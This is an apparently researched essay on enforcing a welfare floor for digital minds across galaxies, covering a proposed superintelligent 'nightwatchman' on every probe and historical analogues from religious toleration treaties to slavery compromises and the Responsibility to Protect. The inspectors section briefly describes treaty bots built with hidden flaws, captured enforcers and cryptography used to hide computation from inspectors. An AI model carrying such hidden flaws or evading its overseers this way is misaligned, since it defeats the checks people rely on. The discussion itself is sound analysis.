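Enforcing a welfare floor in other galaxies would be much harder than enforcing a law within a country. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishing offenders afterwards would not work. Neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a crime and respond, and they might be unable to stop it if space favours defenders. They might never notice the crime at all, because from space a computer full of blissful minds looks much like any other computer. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that, as billions of galaxies drift apart culturally, some star system will do something terrible.

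It therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", a name that Nozick used for a minimal state. The nightwatchman would always have enough power to overrule everyone else in the colony, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would enforce a code with three rules:

- respect other people's property
- don't destroy the universe
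- don't create astronomical suffering

Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between star systems, so H's and S's supporters could keep trading after they separated.

The third rule is much weaker than a guaranteed minimum of welfare for every mind. If each star system could torment a million minds without its total counting as astronomical, 10²² star systems could together torment 10²⁸ minds while all obeying the code.

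Forethought wants enforcement to be 100% reliable. It says this isn't possible today but may become so with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof would be more useful for preventing unauthorised probe launches than for preventing suffering. Engineers can specify a launch precisely, but a program could meet its specification and still miss suffering that its designers failed to define.

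Forethought's main worry is that a bad code might become permanent. Updates would help, but they can't travel faster than light. Ord estimates that three galaxies become unreachable each year, so if the first probes travelled at nearly the speed of light, a correction sent a million years later would never reach about three million of the galaxies those probes could reach. A code that was easy to update would also be easier for rogue groups to change.

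The nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off, once galaxies were too far apart to affect each other. This makes sense if their only job is to prevent the destruction of the universe, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread. But Forethought says the vast majority of lives might be lived after that point, and admits that switching off would leave suffering unchecked. A nightwatchman that enforced a welfare floor would therefore have to stay on permanently.

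### Inspectors, bugs and capture

People may accept inspections more readily if the inspector reports only whether they are complying. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether any crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. The inspector might itself be a mind, and if so, the guaranteed minimum should cover it too.

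The two sides would still have to trust whoever built the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. Rivals could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Alternatively, the less skilled side could build the bot and the other could check it, if the less skilled side could make one that was good enough. Owners might also use cryptography to hide some of what their computers were doing.

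Using several designs would reduce the damage from a single bug. Suppose each design has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw. If all star systems use one design, there is a 0.1% chance that the floor fails everywhere. If they divide equally among 1,000 independent designs, the expected damage is the same, but there is a 63% chance that the floor fails somewhere. Someone who mainly feared a universal disaster would prefer many designs, while someone who absolutely prohibited any failure would prefer one.

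An enforcer that could overrule everyone would also be the worst thing for a malicious group to capture. Suppose 1% of minds would suffer terribly with no enforcer, almost none with a loyal one, and all of them with a captured one. The enforcer then reduces expected suffering only if the chance of capture is below 1%. If only one mind in a million would suffer without an enforcer, the chance of capture must be below one in a million. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

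### One failure in a trillion

Even a tiny failure rate would leave an enormous number of minds unprotected. If each of the 10²² reachable stars supported 10¹⁰ minds, there would be 10³² minds. If the guarantee failed for one in a trillion, 10²⁰ minds would fall below the floor. The same number fell below that level in the earlier example, where half the galaxies were settled and there was no floor, because this universe has far more inhabitants.

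If the failures are at −100 and everyone else is at +50, the main views would judge the result as follows:

| View | Better than an empty universe? |
|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, because the suffering offsets only about one part in 500 billion of the happiness |
| Suffering weighted 1,000 times | Yes, as it would be at any weight below about 500 billion |
| Saturating disvalue, *s*/(*s* + 0.01), plus some value for happy lives | Almost certainly, because the disvalue is only about 10⁻¹⁰ |
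| Goods and bads bounded separately, with one star system halfway to each bound | No better than about equal, because the bads fill 10 billion star systems |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | No |
| Lexical threshold at −90 | No |

For strict negative utilitarians, the floor would still be a huge improvement. If 1% of minds would suffer without it, the floor would reduce the number of suffering minds from 10³⁰ to 10²⁰. Supporters of a lexical threshold would welcome the same reduction. Someone with an absolute prohibition would gain nothing unless there was a real chance of no failures at all. The failure rate would have to be below 1 in 10³² for the expected number of failures to be less than one.

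Fast rescue would help, but not enough for these views. If inspectors ended every failure within one minute, the minds would still suffer for a total of about 190 trillion years. If inspectors also wrongly judged one contented mind in a trillion to be in agony, there would be as many false alarms as real failures. They should therefore respond to an alarm by pausing the mind, which they can reverse, and never by deleting it.

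### What happened to minimum standards for animals

Animal-welfare law offers limited evidence of how minimum standards work for beings that can't complain. Much of the difficulty has been in deciding which animals to protect. The US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to stun livestock before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply it to poultry, including the more than nine billion chickens Americans slaughter each year.

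Laboratory animals had a similar problem. In 2000, to settle a lawsuit, the US Department of Agriculture agreed to start extending the Animal Welfare Act to laboratory rats, mice and birds. Congress responded in 2002 by excluding rats, mice and birds bred for research from the act's definition of an animal.

Standards can also fail to keep up with technology. An 1873 American law barred railways from carrying livestock for more than 28 hours without unloading them for food, water and rest. The industry later switched to trucks, but the Department of Agriculture did not apply the 28-hour rule to them until the 2000s. Many states also exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a practice can become legal once enough farmers adopt it.

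Europe's record on farm animal welfare is mixed. In 1999 the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens, with a deadline of 2012. That year, the European Commission began proceedings against 13 of the 27 member countries for failing to comply. The old cages are now largely gone, but larger "enriched" cages remain legal, with 750 square centimetres per hen, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. The EU has also banned routine tail docking of pigs since the 1990s, yet farmers in most member countries still dock most pigs' tails.

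Inspection has sometimes worked well. In 1996 the animal scientist Temple Grandin surveyed American slaughterhouses and found that only three of ten beef plants stunned at least 95% of cattle with the first shot. After McDonald's began auditing its suppliers in 1999, about nine in ten plants reached that standard. But a plant can meet it while failing to stun one animal in 20 with the first shot, and that failure rate is 50 billion times one in a trillion.

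McDonald's could stop buying from a plant that failed inspection. Groups in different galaxies would have little trade to withhold from each other, so they would depend much more on local enforcers. AI inspectors could watch far more closely than human ones, and many digital minds could describe their own treatment, which farm animals can't. But better inspection would not have protected the laboratory mice, because Congress had changed the definition of a protected animal to exclude them. A guaranteed minimum would therefore need a definition of a protected mind that is at least as hard to narrow as the required level of welfare is to lower.

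## What religious toleration settlements did and did not settle

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Europeans divided territory, churches and public offices among religious groups that regarded each other's worship as a catastrophe. Many Catholics and Protestants believed that heresy led souls to eternal torment. Thomas Aquinas had argued in the thirteenth century that corrupting the faith was much worse than forging money, because faith gives life to the soul and money only supports life on earth. For someone who believed this, no amount of earthly happiness could make up for a false church nearby, much as no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering on a lexical view.

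Opponents of toleration objected to sacrilege as well as to the harm. *Impietas Gravissima* (Gregorowicz 2023) studies the letters papal diplomats wrote about a Polish toleration pact of 1573. One diplomat called the pact "entirely contrary to the honour of God". Another, Cardinal Commendone, told the Polish nobles that different confessions could not live peacefully in one kingdom, just as nobody gets a good harvest from mingled seeds.

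### Augsburg: each ruler chooses

By 1555, two wars had failed to settle the religious conflict in the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of principalities, church lands and self-governing cities in central Europe. In the Peace of Augsburg, Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to attack each other over religion. With some exceptions, each ruler could choose either faith for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families after paying their lord what they owed.

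This settlement was close to a plain split. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in German History in Documents and Images, also forbade rulers to convert each other's subjects or take those subjects under their protection. A Lutheran prince who believed the peasants across the border were going to hell could therefore do little except welcome those who left.

Both sides could accept these terms partly because they expected them to last only until Christians reunited. According to RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, the German lands then had a long period of peace, until the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. But the treaty excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. In the 1560s the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, adopted Calvinism without any clear legal protection.

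The two sides also failed to agree on what should happen if a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory became a Protestant. King Ferdinand, acting for his brother the emperor, decreed that the bishop must give up his post. In the 1580s the archbishop of Cologne, who was also an elector, converted, married and tried to keep his lands. Keeping them would have given Protestants four of the seven votes for emperor, and Bavarian and Spanish troops helped drive him out. In 1629, when Catholic armies were winning the Thirty Years' War, a later emperor ordered Protestants to return church lands they had taken since 1552. The treaty had left it unclear who owned much of this land, and the Catholics used their military advantage to settle the dispute.

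### Warsaw: a promise without penalties

In January 1573, Poland-Lithuania had no king, and its nobles were preparing to elect one. A leading candidate was Henry of Valois, the French king's brother. Many people blamed Henry for taking part in the massacre of French Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day five months earlier. In the Warsaw Confederation, the nobles swore not to kill, imprison, exile or dispossess each other over religion. They also promised to unite against anyone who shed blood for that reason, even if a court had authorised it. As Polish History recounts, they then made Henry swear in Notre Dame Cathedral to uphold the agreement.

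The Confederation protected people of different religions without dividing the country among them. Many Catholic nobles supported it because they wanted peace. Nearly all the bishops protested, and Rome argued that the agreement was void because the clergy had not consented. Gregorowicz reports that when Sigismund Vasa became king in 1587, he added a clause to his oath that reserved the rights of those who disagreed with the Confederation.

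Kempa concludes in *The Warsaw Confederation During the Three Interregnums* that the Confederation's general wording gave non-Catholics no effective protection against mob attacks, which intensified in the late 1590s. Non-Catholics tried to pass laws specifying how to punish the attackers, but Catholics strongly resisted. New kings kept confirming the Confederation's promise while the position of non-Catholics grew weaker. Some Catholics supported their demands in parliament in 1587, but none did in 1632 or 1648. In 1658 parliament ordered the Polish Brethren, who rejected the Trinity, to convert or leave.

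Historians also disagree about whom the promise covered. Kempa includes townspeople, at least those in the royal cities, whereas *Polish Culture in the Renaissance* argues that it bound only the nobles who signed it. Peasants, who were most of the population, had no part in making the agreement.

### Nantes: guarantees from the other side

Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, after 36 years of religious civil war. Protestants (Huguenots) could live anywhere in the kingdom without being forced to act against their conscience. They could hold public office and attend the same schools as Catholics. But the edict allowed them to worship only in specified places, none of them in Paris or within five leagues of it. They also had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and close their shops on Catholic festivals.

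The king backed these rights with separate guarantees. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* describes 150 places of refuge, 51 of them strongholds with Protestant garrisons, and courts with both Catholic and Protestant officers. The king granted the strongholds for eight years and later renewed the term. In the French text of Henri IV's *Édit de Nantes*, he also grants the Protestants 45,000 écus a year, ostensibly for secret business that he does not want to specify. The money helped pay their pastors.

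The king guaranteed the Huguenots' protections, but he was also the person most able to hurt them. He financed the garrisons of their main strongholds and could appoint the governors. The strongholds gave the Huguenots what Infoplease's *Nantes, Edict of* calls "a virtual state within a state", which the crown had good reason to dismantle. Royal troops captured the Protestant port of La Rochelle in 1628, and the next year the Huguenots lost their military privileges. They could still worship, but from then on they depended on the king's goodwill.

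Louis XIV wrote in his memoirs that he would grant the Huguenots nothing new and interpret their existing rights as narrowly as he decently could. From 1681 his officials lodged soldiers in Huguenot homes to force the families to convert. In 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes, although his grandfather had declared it "perpetual and irrevocable". He banned Protestant worship, expelled the pastors, forbade other Huguenots to leave and ordered that newborns be raised as Catholics. About 150,000 of the 730,000 Huguenots had nevertheless escaped by 1700, according to van der Linden's *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (2022).

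Many historians think the French monarchy never meant toleration to last, since even Henry IV hoped that his subjects would eventually share one religion. More recent work puts more weight on memories of the civil wars. Henry had ordered everyone to forget them, but each side passed down stories of the other's massacres, and by the 1660s people were citing these stories to demand retribution. A truce in 1684 affected the timing, because it freed Louis to deal with the Huguenots without fighting abroad as well. Van der Linden combines these explanations and shows that the revocation failed. Many Huguenots worshipped in secret, and France restored religious freedom in 1789.

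### Westphalia: a fixed date and separate votes

The Thirty Years' War killed between 4.5 and 8 million people. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended it in 1648, renewed the Peace of Augsburg but changed the parts that had caused the most trouble. Calvinists gained the same rights as Catholics and Lutherans, but other religions remained illegal.

The negotiators chose 1624 as the baseline for settling who owned what. Whoever had held church property on 1 January of that year could keep it, and subjects who had practised their religion in any part of the year could continue. Protestants had wanted an earlier date and Catholics a later one, because the Catholic side had gained ground during the war. The year had no religious significance, but people could check who had held a church then. A ruler's conversion also no longer changed his subjects' religion. When the Elector of Saxony became a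 Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran.

Catholics under Lutheran rulers, and Lutherans under Catholic ones, received some protection even if they had no rights dating from 1624. The treaty, as reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, allowed them to worship at home, attend churches in neighbouring territories and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. Their neighbours could not exclude them from guilds, hospitals or graveyards because of their religion. But the treaty also set rules for subjects whose lord ordered them to emigrate, so it did not end expulsion altogether. These protections did not apply in most of the Habsburg emperors' own lands.

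The Empire's parliament, the Imperial Diet, could no longer settle religious disputes by majority vote. Its Protestant and Catholic members could separate into two bodies that debated and voted separately, and a decision needed the agreement of both. Each religion therefore had a veto, though individual members did not have one, unlike members of the Polish diet. Elsewhere, the negotiators divided offices between the two religions or had them take turns. Four cities split their offices equally, and Catholic bishops and Protestant princes took turns ruling Osnabrück.

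All the parties, including France and Sweden, promised to defend the peace "without distinction of religion". If a dispute remained unsettled after three years, they had to help the injured side. The Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) adds that the treaties became part of the Empire's constitution in 1654. The negotiators declared in advance that any protest against the religious terms would be void, so Pope Innocent X could condemn the treaty but not veto it.

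Rulers sometimes enforced these terms by mistreating their own minorities. In 1719 the Catholic Elector Palatine took over a Protestant church in Heidelberg. Prussia and other Protestant states retaliated against Catholics in their lands, and the elector backed down. This deterrent did not always work. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg began expelling more than 20,000 Protestants, giving those without property only eight days to leave. Protestant states protested, but the expulsion went ahead. Prussia took in most of the refugees, partly because plague had emptied some of its eastern farmland.

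Despite such violations, the settlement lasted until the Empire collapsed in the early nineteenth century. The balance of power seems to have mattered more to its survival than exhaustion from war. Exhaustion can't explain why it outlasted the Edict of Nantes, because the French were exhausted in 1598, just as people were in 1648. But German Protestants had their own armies and foreign guarantors, while the Huguenots relied on a Catholic king. Foreign Protestants fought Louis XIV from 1689 to 1697 but failed to restore the Edict.

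### From a truce to a principle

John Locke wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in the Netherlands around the time of the revocation. He argued that governments exist to protect life, liberty and property, and that force can't save souls because it can't produce sincere belief. If someone chooses the wrong church, Locke wrote, "it is his own misfortune, no injury to thee". The clergyman Jonas Proast replied that moderate force could make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. The Huguenots' secret worship supports Locke, but the Habsburgs turned largely Protestant Bohemia Catholic within a few generations.

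The Huguenot philosopher Pierre Bayle, whose brother died in a French prison in 1685, relied more on reciprocity. Every church believes it is the true one. If the true church may persecute, every church will claim the right to do so, and the strongest will prevail whether it is true or not. Bayle also defended the rights of a sincere but mistaken conscience, though he recognised the difficulty that a persecutor can be sincere too.

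In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used the religious conflicts of the sixteenth century to distinguish two kinds of peace. In a *modus vivendi*, each side keeps the truce only because it can't expect to win, and will abandon it if the balance of power changes. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the terms for its own moral reasons and would keep to them even if it became dominant.

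The earlier formula for the value of a split shows why a truce is especially fragile between groups that condemn each other. Suppose a group has a share *w* of all resources. It could instead fight a war that costs it *c*, with a probability *p* of winning everything and otherwise losing everything. War is better by its standards if

*p* − *w* > *c*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is again the value of each unit it controls and *b* the disvalue of each unit that others control. If its chance of winning is no greater than its share, peace is better however much it hates what its neighbours do. But the more it hates this, the smaller the military advantage it needs before war looks worthwhile. If *a* and *c* are both 1, its chance of winning must exceed its share by 50 percentage points when *b* is 1, but by only about 1 point when *b* is 100.

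Rawls hoped that a truce could gradually become a consensus. The Catholic Church made such a change when it endorsed a right to religious freedom in 1965, more than three centuries after Innocent X condemned the Peace of Westphalia. The philosopher John Gray thinks people with deeply different values should often settle for a *modus vivendi* and not expect agreement on principles.

Other critics think toleration demeans the people it is supposed to protect. Goethe wrote that it should only be a step towards recognition, because "to tolerate means to insult". The philosopher Rainer Forst uses the Edict of Nantes as an example of toleration as permission, in which an authority lets a minority live differently if the minority accepts a subordinate position. Forst prefers toleration based on respect between equals. A group that settles galaxies could reasonably ask for that respect if its neighbours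 merely found its way of life distasteful. But a neighbour who believed the group was torturing minds could hardly accept the torture as a legitimate way of life, even while respecting the group's members as people.

### Where the comparison with created minds fails

Locke's argument that force cannot produce sincere belief doesn't protect the owners of the medieval war simulation. Soldiers could not make a Huguenot sincerely Catholic, but switching off the simulated soldiers' pain would help them whatever the owners believed. Locke also said that a government need not tolerate a religion that sacrifices infants, since killing infants is illegal outside church too. If the simulated soldiers can suffer, they are more like the infants than like worshippers who choose the wrong church.

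Christians usually held heretics responsible for their own damnation. Children were harder to hold responsible, and Louis XIV's order to baptise newborns shows how dangerous it can be to intervene on behalf of those who have not chosen. Huguenot parents did not think a Catholic upbringing helped their children. The owners of the simulation, by contrast, might agree that agony is bad and deny only that their soldiers feel it. Evidence about the soldiers could settle that dispute, at least in principle, but nobody could check claims about the afterlife.

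A believer could also leave heretics to God's judgement. Stephen Báthory, a devout Catholic king of Poland, said in 1581 that he left each person's conscience to God. People who object on secular grounds to suffering within another group's share of resources have no such judge to rely on, and they expect the suffering to continue if nobody intervenes.

The right to emigrate helped many dissenters, even though using it was expensive and Louis XIV could take it away. Like Kukathas's right of exit, it would do little for digital minds whose makers controlled them completely. Any that got out would need a host with as much reason to accept them as Prussia had to accept emigrants when it had empty farmland to fill.

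The groups could still use some features of Westphalia to keep peace among themselves. They could record who controlled each galaxy on a certain date and agree that a majority could not redistribute the galaxies later. But these rules would protect the torturer's galaxy as much as everyone else's. A balance of power protects only those who have some power or a powerful ally. Created minds might have neither, and allies who copied the method Prussia used in 1719 would have to threaten other minds to protect them.

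Distance could make a truce between galaxies easier to keep than one between German princes, because invasion would be difficult. But Catholics and Protestants spent centuries trading, arguing and living near each other before many of them accepted toleration on principle. Groups that could no longer exchange messages could not change each other's minds, and their truce could last indefinitely while the suffering went on.

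## Human-rights limits on sovereignty and moral objections across borders

The United States tried to keep a truce of this kind over slavery by dividing its western territory between slave and free labour. This is probably the closest historical test of a territorial split, because the two sides disagreed about whether enslaved people were victims or property, and enslaved people had no say in the agreement.

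### A line across a continent

At the end of 1819 the United States had eleven slave states and eleven free ones, and Missouri was applying to join as a slave state. Congress admitted it together with Maine, a free state. It also banned slavery north of latitude 36°30' in the rest of the Louisiana Territory, which the country had bought from France. The ban lasted 34 years, although the text in the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)* prohibited slavery there "forever".

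The same clause let owners reclaim anyone who escaped north of the line. The Constitution already gave them this right in the free states, but many northerners resisted, and several states forbade their officials to help. Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Federal commissioners decided each case without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone south and $5 for letting them go. Marshals could order bystanders to join a pursuit, and anyone who obstructed one risked a $1,000 fine and six months in prison.

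Northerners who were willing to ignore slavery in the South therefore had to help enforce it at home. In 1854 federal troops escorted Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia, through Boston to a ship that took him back. Slaveholders didn't ignore the North either, because they regarded antislavery writing as an incitement to revolt. From 1836 to 1844 they and their northern allies stopped the House of Representatives from discussing petitions against slavery.

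The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 repealed the Missouri Compromise line and let settlers in the two new territories vote on slavery. This gave both sides a reason to send in voters. In Kansas's 1855 legislative election, people cast 6,307 ballots, although a recent census had counted only 2,905 eligible voters. Many voters had crossed the border from Missouri for the day. Political violence in Kansas killed more than 50 people over the next few years.

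Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live in Illinois and then in territory north of the 1820 line. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black people whose ancestors had come to the country as slaves could not be US citizens, even if they were free, so Scott had no right to sue in federal court. He also wrote that Congress had no constitutional power to ban slavery in the territories, as it had done in the Missouri Compromise, because a ban took away owners' property without due process of law.

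In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories but leave it alone in the states. Seven slave states seceded before he took office. The war that followed killed about 700,000 people, and the country abolished slavery in 1865.

The Missouri Compromise's division between slave and free territory failed partly because the two shares were never really separate. They had a common government that either side might capture, each new territory reopened the dispute, and enslaved people kept escaping across the line. Groups that divided all the reachable galaxies at the start might avoid these problems, because there would be no new territory to fight over and their victims would have nowhere to run. But even while the Compromise held, it limited where slavery could spread but not how many people owners could enslave. The enslaved population grew from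 about 1.5 million in 1820 to 3.2 million in 1850.

Abolitionists disagreed about whether the free states should separate completely from the slave states. William Lloyd Garrison wanted the free states to leave the Union so that they would no longer share the guilt of slavery or have to return fugitives. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, came to reject this. He compared it to clearing your conscience on a pirate ship by jumping into a boat and leaving the captives behind. Separation would have satisfied people who mainly objected to being accomplices, but not those who objected to what slavery did to the slaves.

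### Stopping other countries' slave ships

Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807 and then tried to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it killed about 5,000 Britons, mainly through disease, and cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which recipients may spend where they like, averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

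Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest of the 1.78% came from what Britain gave up, such as the profits of slave trading and exports to its West Indian colonies. The rest also includes £20 million in compensation to slave owners, while the people they had enslaved got nothing. So the 1.78% is mainly what it cost Britain to give up a profitable wrong, rather than to stop others from committing it. But the 0.05% leaves out the lives lost and the risk of war. The campaign caused war scares with the United States and Spain and helped worsen relations with France.

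The slave trade continued after British abolition because slavers sailed under other flags. They shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the British navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but its patrols were at best modestly successful. The largest fall came after Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1850. Britain had some influence on that decision too. Kaufmann and Pape describe British warships entering Brazil's harbours and burning slave ships three months before Brazil committed itself to ending the trade.

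Britain was much more careful with stronger countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to it, but it backed down when the United States objected. France suspended an agreement on searches in 1845. These exceptions weakened the campaign, because any slaver could raise an American flag. The United States did not agree to mutual searches until 1862.

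Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for distant strangers would have been enough to sustain such an effort. The campaign's core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England who saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish the nation. They could keep the policy going because their votes often decided close elections. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds another motive. By 1807 Parliament knew that the United States would probably end slave imports the next year, and it didn't want the Americans to get the moral credit.

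None of this made freedom less valuable to the people on the captured ships, but it suggests that a group's willingness to make sacrifices is poor evidence that its cause is just. Religious fervour could also drive a costly campaign to stop other groups from creating artificial minds, even very happy ones.

### The legal minimum after 1945

Before the Second World War, international law left governments largely free to mistreat their own citizens. Even the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the war, declined to treat the persecution of German Jews before September 1939 as a crime against humanity, because prosecutors had not sufficiently proved its connection to the war.

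The Genocide Convention of 1948 removed the need for such a connection to war by requiring countries that join to prevent and punish genocide in peacetime as well. It defines genocide as any of five acts, including killing and preventing births, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The negotiators left out political groups, partly because the Soviet Union objected. They also left out the destruction of a group's culture.

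The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the next day, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. It covers far more, including freedom from torture and the rights to education and paid holidays, but it was not a binding treaty. Later treaties made many of these rights legally binding on the countries that joined them.

Some prohibitions apply even if countries agree to ignore them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if it conflicts with a "peremptory norm", a rule that the international community as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission gave a list of examples, which it did not claim was complete:

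- aggression
- genocide
- crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of humanitarian law
- racial discrimination and apartheid
- slavery
- torture
- the right of self-determination, which countries must not deny

Peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, are the nearest thing in international law to side constraints. Two countries can't make torture lawful by promising to tolerate it on each other's territory. Such an agreement is void, although that doesn't mean anyone will stop the torture. The guarantors of the Peace of Westphalia had no such general rule to enforce, since they were defending the terms of one treaty.

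### The Responsibility to Protect

In 1994 the world failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians without permission from the UN Security Council. Governments tried to address both inaction and unauthorised force at a summit in 2005. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* explains that they accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state "manifestly" fails and peaceful means are inadequate, other countries are prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action.

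The most important test came in Libya in March 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching rebel-held Benghazi, and he had promised to show the rebels no mercy. The UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but not an occupation. Ten members voted in favour, and Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. Western aircraft halted the advance within days. NATO then kept bombing until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

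Russia, China and South Africa complained that NATO had used permission to protect civilians as permission to change the regime. A House of Commons committee largely agreed in 2016, and concluded that the British government had failed to establish how serious the threat to civilians was. Defenders of the campaign reply that Gaddafi's forces were still shelling other cities and that civilians would not have been safe while he ruled. This may be true, but people could say the same of almost any abusive government. Anyone allowed to enforce a narrow rule in another group's galaxies could use this argument to take them over. Libya itself fell into another civil war in 2014.

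Russia and China cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. It is hard to tell how much Libya influenced their votes, because Russia was allied with Syria's government and had other reasons to protect it.

Most governments still support the responsibility to protect but complain about how countries apply it. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called it "an unfulfilled promise" on its twentieth anniversary. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026), 20 speakers representing 68 countries raised concerns about double standards in July 2026, especially over Gaza. Most of those who discussed the Security Council criticised its failure to act.

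A few governments rejected the principle itself. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*, Cuba's delegate objected that there were no clear criteria for who decides when the principle applies. Mexico, speaking also for France, asked more countries to support voluntary restraint in using the veto during mass atrocities. The proposal already had 118 supporters, but it can't work unless the permanent members agree.

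### The Gambia sues Myanmar

Countries can challenge each other's conduct in court without sending an army. In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small country in West Africa, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that every country in the convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. In effect, it accepted that what a government does to a minority on its own territory concerns every member.

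The court gave its final decision on 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* summarises the main findings:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did Myanmar commit genocide? | Yes, by 9 votes to 6 |
| Did it fail to prevent genocide? | Yes, 9–6 |
| Did it fail to punish those responsible? | Yes, 11–4 |
| Did it fail to pass the laws the convention requires? | Yes, 14–1 |
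| Did it directly and publicly incite genocide? | No, 14–1 |

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found Myanmar guilty of genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had found a state guilty of genocide, according to the news agency AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects, let refugees return safely, and restore their property or pay compensation.

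The six judges who dissented on genocide had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses. But they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain the attacks, so an intent to destroy the group was not the only reasonable inference. The majority accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but whether those deaths counted as genocide depended on the killers' purpose. The definition of genocide, like a ban on torture, would not cover suffering caused through indifference.

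Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that Myanmar can't appeal the ruling. Myanmar's government called it unfair, AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If Myanmar refuses to comply, The Gambia can turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto enforcement.

### Refusing to buy

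A country that won't use force can still refuse to trade. In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of most seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel. It made exceptions, including one for hunts by Inuit and other Indigenous communities. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules normally forbid discrimination between members but allow measures "necessary to protect public morals".

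The WTO's Appellate Body decided the case in May 2014:

- It upheld a finding that the ban was provisionally necessary to protect public morals. Moral concern about seals could therefore be a ground for restricting trade, even though many of the hunts took place abroad.
- It ruled that the EU had not justified how it applied the ban, particularly the Indigenous exception. The EU had not explained how this exception fitted its concern for seals, which can also suffer in Indigenous hunts. The criteria were vague, and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada.
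- It did not decide whether the public-morals rule has any territorial limit.

The EU kept the ban and changed the exceptions in 2015. Canada had also argued that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and other hunts. The Appellate Body replied that members may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. Governments can therefore be stricter about cruelty in an industry that barely exists in their own country than on their own farms.

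*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a similar dispute within the United States. In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork in the state if it comes from breeding pigs that could not turn around freely in their pens, or from those pigs' offspring. The rule applies equally to Californian farms, but Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce very little, so most of the farms it affects are outside the state. Pork producers argued that California was interfering with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control.

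The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit:

- All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business in other states. The producers had not claimed that California discriminated against outsiders.
- By five votes to four, the Court also rejected the claim that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits. The five did not all have the same reason. Three thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits in this case, and four thought the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Two of the justices held both views.
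- The four dissenters would have sent the case back so that a lower court could reconsider that claim.

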